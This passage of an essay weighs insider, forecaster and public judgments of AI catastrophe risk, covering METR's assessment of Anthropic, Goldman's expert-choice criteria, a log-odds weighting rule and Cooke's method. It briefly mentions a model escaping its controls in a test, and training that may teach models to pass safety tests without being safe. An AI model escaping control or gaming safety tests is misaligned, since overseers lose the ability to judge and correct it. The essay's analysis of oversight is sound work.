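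Here the public statement understated what the company's products could do, although people often suspect AI companies of exaggerating. A company has reason to make progress sound fast when it is selling a model, but it may prefer a lower figure in a risk report, where fast progress can trigger new duties.

METR's estimate is uncertain too. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) With a range that wide, nobody could be confident whether the company's speedup in the summer had been above or below 2 times.

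Readers can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where the cuts affected them. It had less freedom in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it didn't do so or remove anything. Both reviews give the public a second opinion from people who have seen more of the evidence, but the public still has to trust them.

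### Why this record says little about disasters

All these checks concern what AI could do within a few years, or how fast it was improving. Being right about that doesn't make someone right about the chance of a rare disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants who had forecast the 38 short-term questions accurately gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk than those who had done badly.

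Underestimating AI progress also explains only part of the superforecasters' lower estimates. After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the median superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. The rest of the disagreement must be about what such AI would do and how people would respond.

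Scoring can't easily settle the disagreement about extinction by 2100. Almost nobody would be left to compare the scores after an extinction, and if humanity survives, the scores will barely differ. The experts' 3% forecast would then have a Brier score of 0.0009, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would have one of about 0.00001. Both are nearly perfect, and the difference between them is less than a fortieth of the penalty for giving an 80% chance to a single event that then happens.

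Reciprocal scoring was meant to get round this problem, and it favoured the sceptics. The top fifth of experts at predicting other people's answers put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, far below the 3% for all AI experts, but that group had only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts together, so they could all share the same mistake.

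The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. In another question about capability, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Forecasts of smaller, more frequent harms, such as LEAP's estimates of annual losses to cybercrime, would be a closer test of who understands AI's dangers, because each year's losses can be compared with each group's predictions. But a good record on cybercrime would be weak evidence about extinction, because a loss of control could happen in ways unlike any past crime.

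## When insider judgments deserve more weight, and when less

Past forecasts can't show who is right about rare disasters, but governments, companies and voters still have to act on somebody's judgment. They could defer to the people who know the systems or to forecasters with good records, or they could give a say to the people AI might harm.

### Three views on whom to trust

The argument for deferring to insiders is that they have seen evidence nobody else has. An engineer who has tested an unreleased model knows how its safeguards failed, while outsiders are judging models that are months old. Outsiders can't easily get this evidence because companies keep much of it secret. People with close technical knowledge have also judged risk better in the past, as when NASA's working engineers estimated the space shuttle's risk much more accurately than its managers did. On this view, anyone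 who dismisses insiders because of their salaries ignores the best information available.

The argument for trusting forecasters is that understanding how something works is a different skill from predicting what will happen. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), cite a long study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. An outsider can also check a forecaster's record without understanding the subject. But nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in 2022.

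The argument for giving weight to the judgments of people at risk is about consent. A surgeon usually knows better than the patient how likely an operation is to go wrong, but the patient decides whether to have it. MIT's expert panel thought that the people most exposed to AI's risks were not those most responsible for dealing with them. MIT notes that aviation and medicine have the same split. Those industries make up for it with binding standards, enforcement and liability, which AI mostly lacks. But having the right to refuse a risk doesn't make people good at judging whether it is 5% or 0.5%.

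A reader can accept parts of all three arguments. Insiders and forecasters each claim to be better at judging how large the risk is, while the people at risk mainly claim a right to decide whether anyone should take it.

### Choosing between experts without being one

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice lacks the expertise to check their conclusions, so Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use instead. All five are harder to use for AI risk than for most subjects.

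| Evidence | What a novice can look for | Difficulty with AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other can't | Companies keep some of the evidence secret |
| Agreement | Most other experts take one side | Experts may have copied one another |
| Credentials | Other experts have trained or approved this one | No qualification exists in predicting AI catastrophe |
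| Interests | Only one expert gains from the conclusion | Both often have something to gain |
| Track record | One expert's past predictions came true | Nobody has predicted an AI catastrophe that then happened |

*Source for the first two columns: Goldman.*

Goldman's most useful argument for judging AI insiders is that an expert who only repeats another expert's view adds no evidence. Suppose an expert accepts a certain kind of claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The expert's acceptance of a claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by 4. If an equally reliable expert studies the question separately and agrees, the odds rise by another factor of 4, to 16 times their original level. But a second expert who repeats whatever the first one says would agree whether or not the claim was true, so the odds stay at 4 times their original level.

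The same is true of a follower who agrees only some of the time. If the follower agrees 40% of the time whether the first expert is right or wrong, the agreement still adds nothing. A second opinion helps only if its author is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than wrong.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. For example, followers who chose their leader carefully might add some evidence, because their choice would suggest that the leader is reliable. But they would still count for less than people who had checked the claim themselves.

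Staff at an AI company read the same internal reports and talk to the same colleagues, so warnings about a model from a hundred of them are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate investigations would be. One employee who reran the test behind the warnings, and could have found it faulty, adds more evidence than dozens who only heard about the result.

On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have mainly funded studies of drugs that already looked promising, so bias needn't explain the whole gap. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because then other experts can't expose them. For instance, researchers who compete for funding may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence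 to outsiders. This could apply to nonprofits that study AI's dangers as well as to companies that sell AI.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 in advance, but anyone standing there on that day can. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. AI researchers can build the same kind of record by predicting test results, but nobody can build one by predicting extinctions.

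### When experience produces skill

Someone without a published record may still have learned a great deal from experience. Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein largely studied professionals with excellent intuitions, such as firefighting commanders. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but they mostly agreed.

Kahneman and Klein argue that skill requires two conditions. The work must contain signs that reliably indicate what will happen, and people must have a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They describe intensive care nurses who noticed that newborns had dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain at first how they knew, but they had seen many sick babies and had soon found out whether they were right. Stock pickers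 lack the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public sign that it will rise.

The same person can be skilled at one task and poor at another that looks similar, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Auditors may be good at judging whether customers will pay their bills and much worse at spotting fraud. An AI engineer may find out within days whether a change to a model's training improved its test scores, and can learn from hundreds of such changes, but has to wait until 2040 to check a forecast of that year's unemployment.

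Some feedback makes people's judgment worse. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease, which confirmed his predictions.

AI safety tests could mislead engineers in a similar way. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether AI companies' training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. An engineer who watched a model pass a hundred such tests would become more confident but no better at judging its safety.

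Confidence is a poor guide to which insider to believe. Kahneman and Klein found that people can't reliably tell their skilled intuitions from their unskilled ones. People also become overconfident when many pieces of weak evidence agree. A better guide is how often an insider has made this kind of judgment and how soon they learned whether they were right.

These conditions apply to intuition, not to analysis such as an engineer's calculation of a failure rate from thousands of test results. But a careful written forecast of AI catastrophe also depends on assumptions that nobody has been able to check. This applies equally to builders and to superforecasters, who usually learn from questions that resolve within months or a few years.

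### A rule for combining estimates

A simple rule can help someone decide how much weight to give an estimate from insiders and another from a forecaster, but the rule depends on judgments about how wrong each source is likely to be.

The rule uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.20, and a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of −4.60. On this scale, 1% to 2% is about as big a step as 10% to 18%, because both roughly double the odds. An ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, which depends mostly on the higher figure.

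We can then think of each person's answer as having three parts:

answer = truth + shared bias + individual error

Individual errors vary from person to person. If their standard deviation is s, averaging the answers of n people reduces the variance from these errors to s²/n. Everyone in the group has the same shared bias, so averaging doesn't reduce it at all. We don't know how large it is or in which direction it goes, and b is the standard deviation that expresses this uncertainty. The group's average therefore has a total variance of:

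V = s²/n + b²

Now suppose we combine two sources by giving one a share w of the weight and the other 1 − w. If their errors are independent, the variance of the result is w²V<sub>1</sub> + (1 − w)²V<sub>2</sub>. This is smallest when wV<sub>1</sub> = (1 − w)V<sub>2</sub>, which means that each source's weight should be proportional to 1/V:

weight = 1/(s²/n + b²)

In a hypothetical case, an insider puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10%, and an outside forecaster puts it at 1%. The insider knows the systems well, so s is only 0.8, but may share a strong bias with colleagues, so b is 1.5. A b of 1.5 means the true odds could easily differ from the insider's estimate by a factor of 4.5 in either direction. The forecaster knows less about AI, so s is 1.5, but has less reason to be biased, so b is 0.5.

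| Insiders who say 10% | b for insiders | Insiders' share of the weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 | 46% | 3.0% |
| A hundred | 1.5 | 53% | 3.4% |
| One | 0.5 | 74% | 5.6% |

Adding 99 more insiders hardly changes the result, because they would all have the same bias. Even a million insiders would leave it at 3.4%. The result changes far more if we are surer that a single insider is unbiased. This is another form of Goldman's argument about followers, with b measuring what the members of a group have in common.

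Adding people to a group helps more when they share little bias. With one insider and a hundred forecasters like the one in the example, the combined estimate would fall to 1.2%. But forecasters may share mistakes too. If b were also 1.5 for the single forecaster, the combined estimate would rise from 3.0% to 4.2%.

The rule assumes, among other things, that the person using it starts with no view favouring any answer. Someone who has one can include it as another source. For example, a reader who began at 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 2, would end up at 1.3% instead of 3.0%.

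The sources must also be independent. If the forecaster reached 1% after reading insiders' blog posts, the rule would count some evidence twice. The rule also treats upward and downward bias as equally likely. Someone who thinks company staff usually understate the odds by half should first double the staff's odds, which turns 10% into 18%, and then use b for the remaining uncertainty.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

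Many insiders make statements without giving a probability. People tend to take a statement more seriously when the speaker is likely to lose money, status or work by making it. A likelihood ratio can show how much more seriously they should take it. The ratio is the chance that the person would make the statement if the risk were high, divided by the chance that they would make it if the risk were low.

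Imagine that an engineer would warn the public 30% of the time if the risk were high and 5% of the time if it were low. A warning would then multiply the odds of high risk by 6 (30 ÷ 5). But if frightening statements attract investors, the engineer might give a warning 20% of the time even if the risk were low. The warning would then multiply the odds by only 1.5 (30 ÷ 20). Someone who put the chance of high risk at 3% before the warning would raise it to 16% in the first case and to 4.4% in the second.

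The staff warnings of autumn 2026 probably fall at different points between these two cases. A general statement that AI could kill everyone may help a company look important, so its ratio could be close to 1.5. An employee who describes how their employer's model escaped its controls in a test is more likely to lose their job and less likely to impress customers, so that warning deserves a higher ratio. It also gives outsiders something specific to investigate.

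Each warning multiplies the odds by 6 only if the speakers reached their views separately. If a second employee would join in 60% of the time after a colleague spoke out, whether or not the risk was high, the second warning leaves the odds unchanged.

Silence is weaker evidence than a warning, especially when contracts discourage people from speaking. In the first case, an engineer's silence multiplies the odds of high risk by 0.74 (70 ÷ 95), which is mildly reassuring. A strict contract might cut the chance of a warning to 6% if the risk is high and 1% if it is low. A warning would still multiply the odds by 6, but silence would multiply them by 0.95 (94 ÷ 99), which is almost no reassurance.

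Reassurance can also go against the speaker's interest. A safety researcher whose funding depends on donors' fear of AI could lose money by saying that a danger is small. If the researcher would say so 30% of the time when the risk was low and 5% of the time when it was high, we should divide our odds of high risk by 6 after hearing it. We learn very little when a company spokesperson calls a product safe, because the spokesperson would say that in nearly any circumstances.

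### Where insiders know more

Judging AI risk involves separate questions about whether a capability will arrive, whether it will cause harm, how severe the harm would be and whether the risk is acceptable. Insiders have a large advantage on parts of the first two questions and little or none on the last two, so giving all their judgments the same weight would be misleading.

| Judgment | Who should usually count most |
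|---|---|
| Arrival within a year or two | Insiders |
| Arrival in later decades | Insiders and forecasters together |
| Harm: whether safeguards will fail | Insiders who test them |
| Harm: how people and institutions will react | Specialists in the affected area, such as police, nurses and economists |
| Severity | Those specialists, and people who have suffered similar harm |
| Acceptability | People who would bear the risk |

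Insiders have the clearest advantage in predicting what AI will be able to do in the next year or two, because they have seen unreleased models and get quick feedback on their predictions. The 2022 tournament offers some support for this, since AI experts underestimated progress less than superforecasters did. But most of those experts had no access to a company's newest models. Insiders' advantage shrinks for longer-range predictions, such as those for 2045, because nobody has seen the systems that will exist then.

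Whether a capable system will cause harm depends partly on the system and partly on the people and institutions around it. Someone who has spent months trying to break a model's safeguards should be better than an outsider at judging whether criminals could break them, but may know little about how banks detect fraud. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about AI's effects. Knowledge of unreleased models would do little to settle that disagreement.

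Builders have no special knowledge of how severe a harm would be, such as how many people a new virus would kill or how long a town takes to recover after its main employer closes. Goldman notes that a field that leaves out certain viewpoints may fail to gather relevant evidence or to see why it matters. People who have lost benefits because of a computer error may know of harms that an engineer would not think to count.

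Insiders' views on whether a risk is acceptable deserve no extra weight, because acceptability is a value judgment. Most people at risk can't judge the probability of harm themselves, so a workable arrangement is for them or their representatives to set a limit on the risk and for better-informed people to estimate whether a system exceeds it.

Weighing each judgment separately can give a surprising overall estimate. Say that an insider sees an 80% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive and a 5% chance that it will then cause a disaster, for an overall chance of 4%. An outsider who studies disasters puts these at 30% and 10%, for an overall chance of 3%. We give the insider three times the outsider's weight on arrival and the outsider three times the insider's weight on harm. Combining the log-odds gives:

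- Arrival: 70%
- Disaster if it arrives: 8.4%
- Overall: 0.70 × 8.4% = 5.9%

The result is higher than either person's overall estimate, because each was more optimistic about the part that the other knew better.

A warning should also change only the judgment it concerns. Suppose someone puts the chance that a capability will arrive at 20% and the chance that it would then cause a disaster at 25%, so the overall chance of disaster is 5%. If an insider's warning about failed safeguards multiplies the odds of disaster after arrival by 6, that chance rises to 67% and the overall chance to 13%. Multiplying the overall odds by 6 would instead give 24%, because it would treat the warning as evidence that the capability was also more likely to arrive.

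### Weighting people by their answers to test questions

Instead of guessing who deserves more weight, we could test people. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for doing this, which engineers and scientists have used to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. It works as follows:

1. The organiser writes a set of test questions, often 10 or more, from the experts' field. The organiser knows the answers or soon will, but the experts do not.
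2. For each question, every expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer.
3. The organiser scores each expert's calibration, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly through bad luck.
4. The organiser also scores how informative the expert is, giving higher marks for narrower ranges.
5. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

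Narrower ranges increase an expert's weight only if the expert is also well calibrated. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss the answer about twice. Suppose one expert uses wide ranges, misses twice and scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information. Another uses narrow ranges, misses eight times and scores 0.005 for calibration and 2 for information. Multiplying each expert's scores gives weights of 0.5 and 0.01, so the first expert gets 98% of the total.

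Colson and Cooke (2017) compared this method with a simple average of experts' answers in 33 studies. They used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. On a score that combined calibration and information, Cooke's method did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Its weighted answers were much more informative than the simple averages but somewhat less well calibrated.

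AI companies could supply many suitable questions because they constantly run tests whose results nobody knows in advance. Before each test, engineers, executives, outside forecasters and safety researchers could predict how often a safeguard would fail or how long a model would take to find a software flaw. Readers could then give more weight to these predictions than to the forecasters' job titles.

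Skill at these questions might not carry over to judging the risk of catastrophes, though. The organiser should at least use different questions for different judgments, such as questions about model test results for capabilities and about annual fraud losses for harm. Nobody can write good test questions about acceptability, because it has no correct answer.

### Evaluators inside the company

Another approach is to let outsiders see what insiders see. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR's staff the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of that information could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see it and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators must be independent, so they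 can't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

*Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data or details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

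In the weighting rule's terms, the aim is to keep an insider's low s while reducing b. In the earlier example, reducing b raised the combined estimate from 3.0% to 5.6%, but only because the insider was the more worried of the two. If the insider had been less worried, trusting the insider more would have lowered the estimate.

An evaluator may still be biased by its ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away METR's authority at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

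This criticism is fair, especially when Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. A bank examiner's power comes from law, and a bank can't end an inspection it dislikes. But METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's risk reports in public, which would be odd for an evaluator that only wanted to please the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. A value of b between those for staff and outsiders seems reasonable. If b were 1, the combined estimate in the example would be 4.1%.

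Access also doesn't guarantee a clear answer. For the autumn assessment, METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on one measure, but only 1.4 times as fast when they included other developers' models in the analysis. To explain the difference, they suggested that the measure might have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic removed could support several interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what it meant.

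A more basic problem, in Cotra's view, is that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Without an agreed standard, an AI evaluator often has to rely on personal judgment, whereas an accountant can check a bank's books against written rules. If poor methods raised the evaluator's s from 0.8 to 1.5, the combined estimate in the example would be 3.2% even with b at 0.5, and almost all the benefit of independence would be lost.

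People outside the company still have to take much of this on trust. In November, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the material it had removed from METR's report. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined on the company's behalf to give the committee the full version, but accepted that the removals make METR's work hard for others to verify. This admission goes slightly against the company's interest, but it did the company little harm because METR had already said publicly that most of its best evidence was missing.

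A single evaluator can also examine several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. An evaluator who has seen all four companies' models can tell whether a worrying result is unusual, while an employee who has seen only one company's models would have to guess.

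### Can anyone measure bias?

The obvious objection to the weighting rule is that nobody knows b. Measuring an insider's bias about extinction requires knowing the true risk, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the insider's judgment. The result might therefore look precise while depending on a made-up number. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is also pessimistic about choosing between experts by assessing their reliability and, as its title indicates, proposes that philosophers abandon the problem.

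But people who leave bias out of the calculation are also choosing a number, because they are setting b to zero. With b at zero for insiders, a hundred of them would pull the combined estimate in the example up to 9.9%, and the forecaster would have almost no influence on it. Similarly, a legislator who refuses to choose between experts still relies on someone's estimate when voting.

A better response is to try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. With one insider and one forecaster, the results are:

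| b for the insider | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 4.1% |
| 1.5 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% |

If the people at risk would accept no more than a 1% chance of disaster, every value of b leads to the same decision, so no one needs to settle the argument about the insider's bias. If they would accept 4%, the decision depends on whether b is above or below about 1, so it would be worth getting better evidence.

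Cooke's test questions could supply some of that evidence, because they allow estimates of b and s, the numbers that the weighting rule needs. Suppose ten engineers predict how often attackers will get past a safeguard, and their average answer is 2%. In the test, attackers succeed 6% of the time, so the group's average was too low by about 1.1 on the log-odds scale. Over many tests, the typical size of these group errors gives an estimate of b, and the spread of the engineers' answers around their own average gives an estimate of s.

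Comparisons between employers can also help. In the cancer drug studies that Goldman cites, the odds of an unfavourable conclusion were almost 12 times as high when a nonprofit sponsored the study, a difference of about 2.5 in log-odds. Bias may explain only part of that difference, but it shows that a b of 1.5 for people with a strong financial interest isn't far-fetched.

None of these measurements covers judgments about extinction. Engineers could be unbiased about next week's test and badly biased about whether their life's work might kill people, so b should be larger for catastrophes than for anything they have been tested on. How much larger is a matter of judgment, which makes it tempting to choose a high b for whichever group gives an unwelcome answer. Writing down s and b for each group before seeing its estimates would make that harder.
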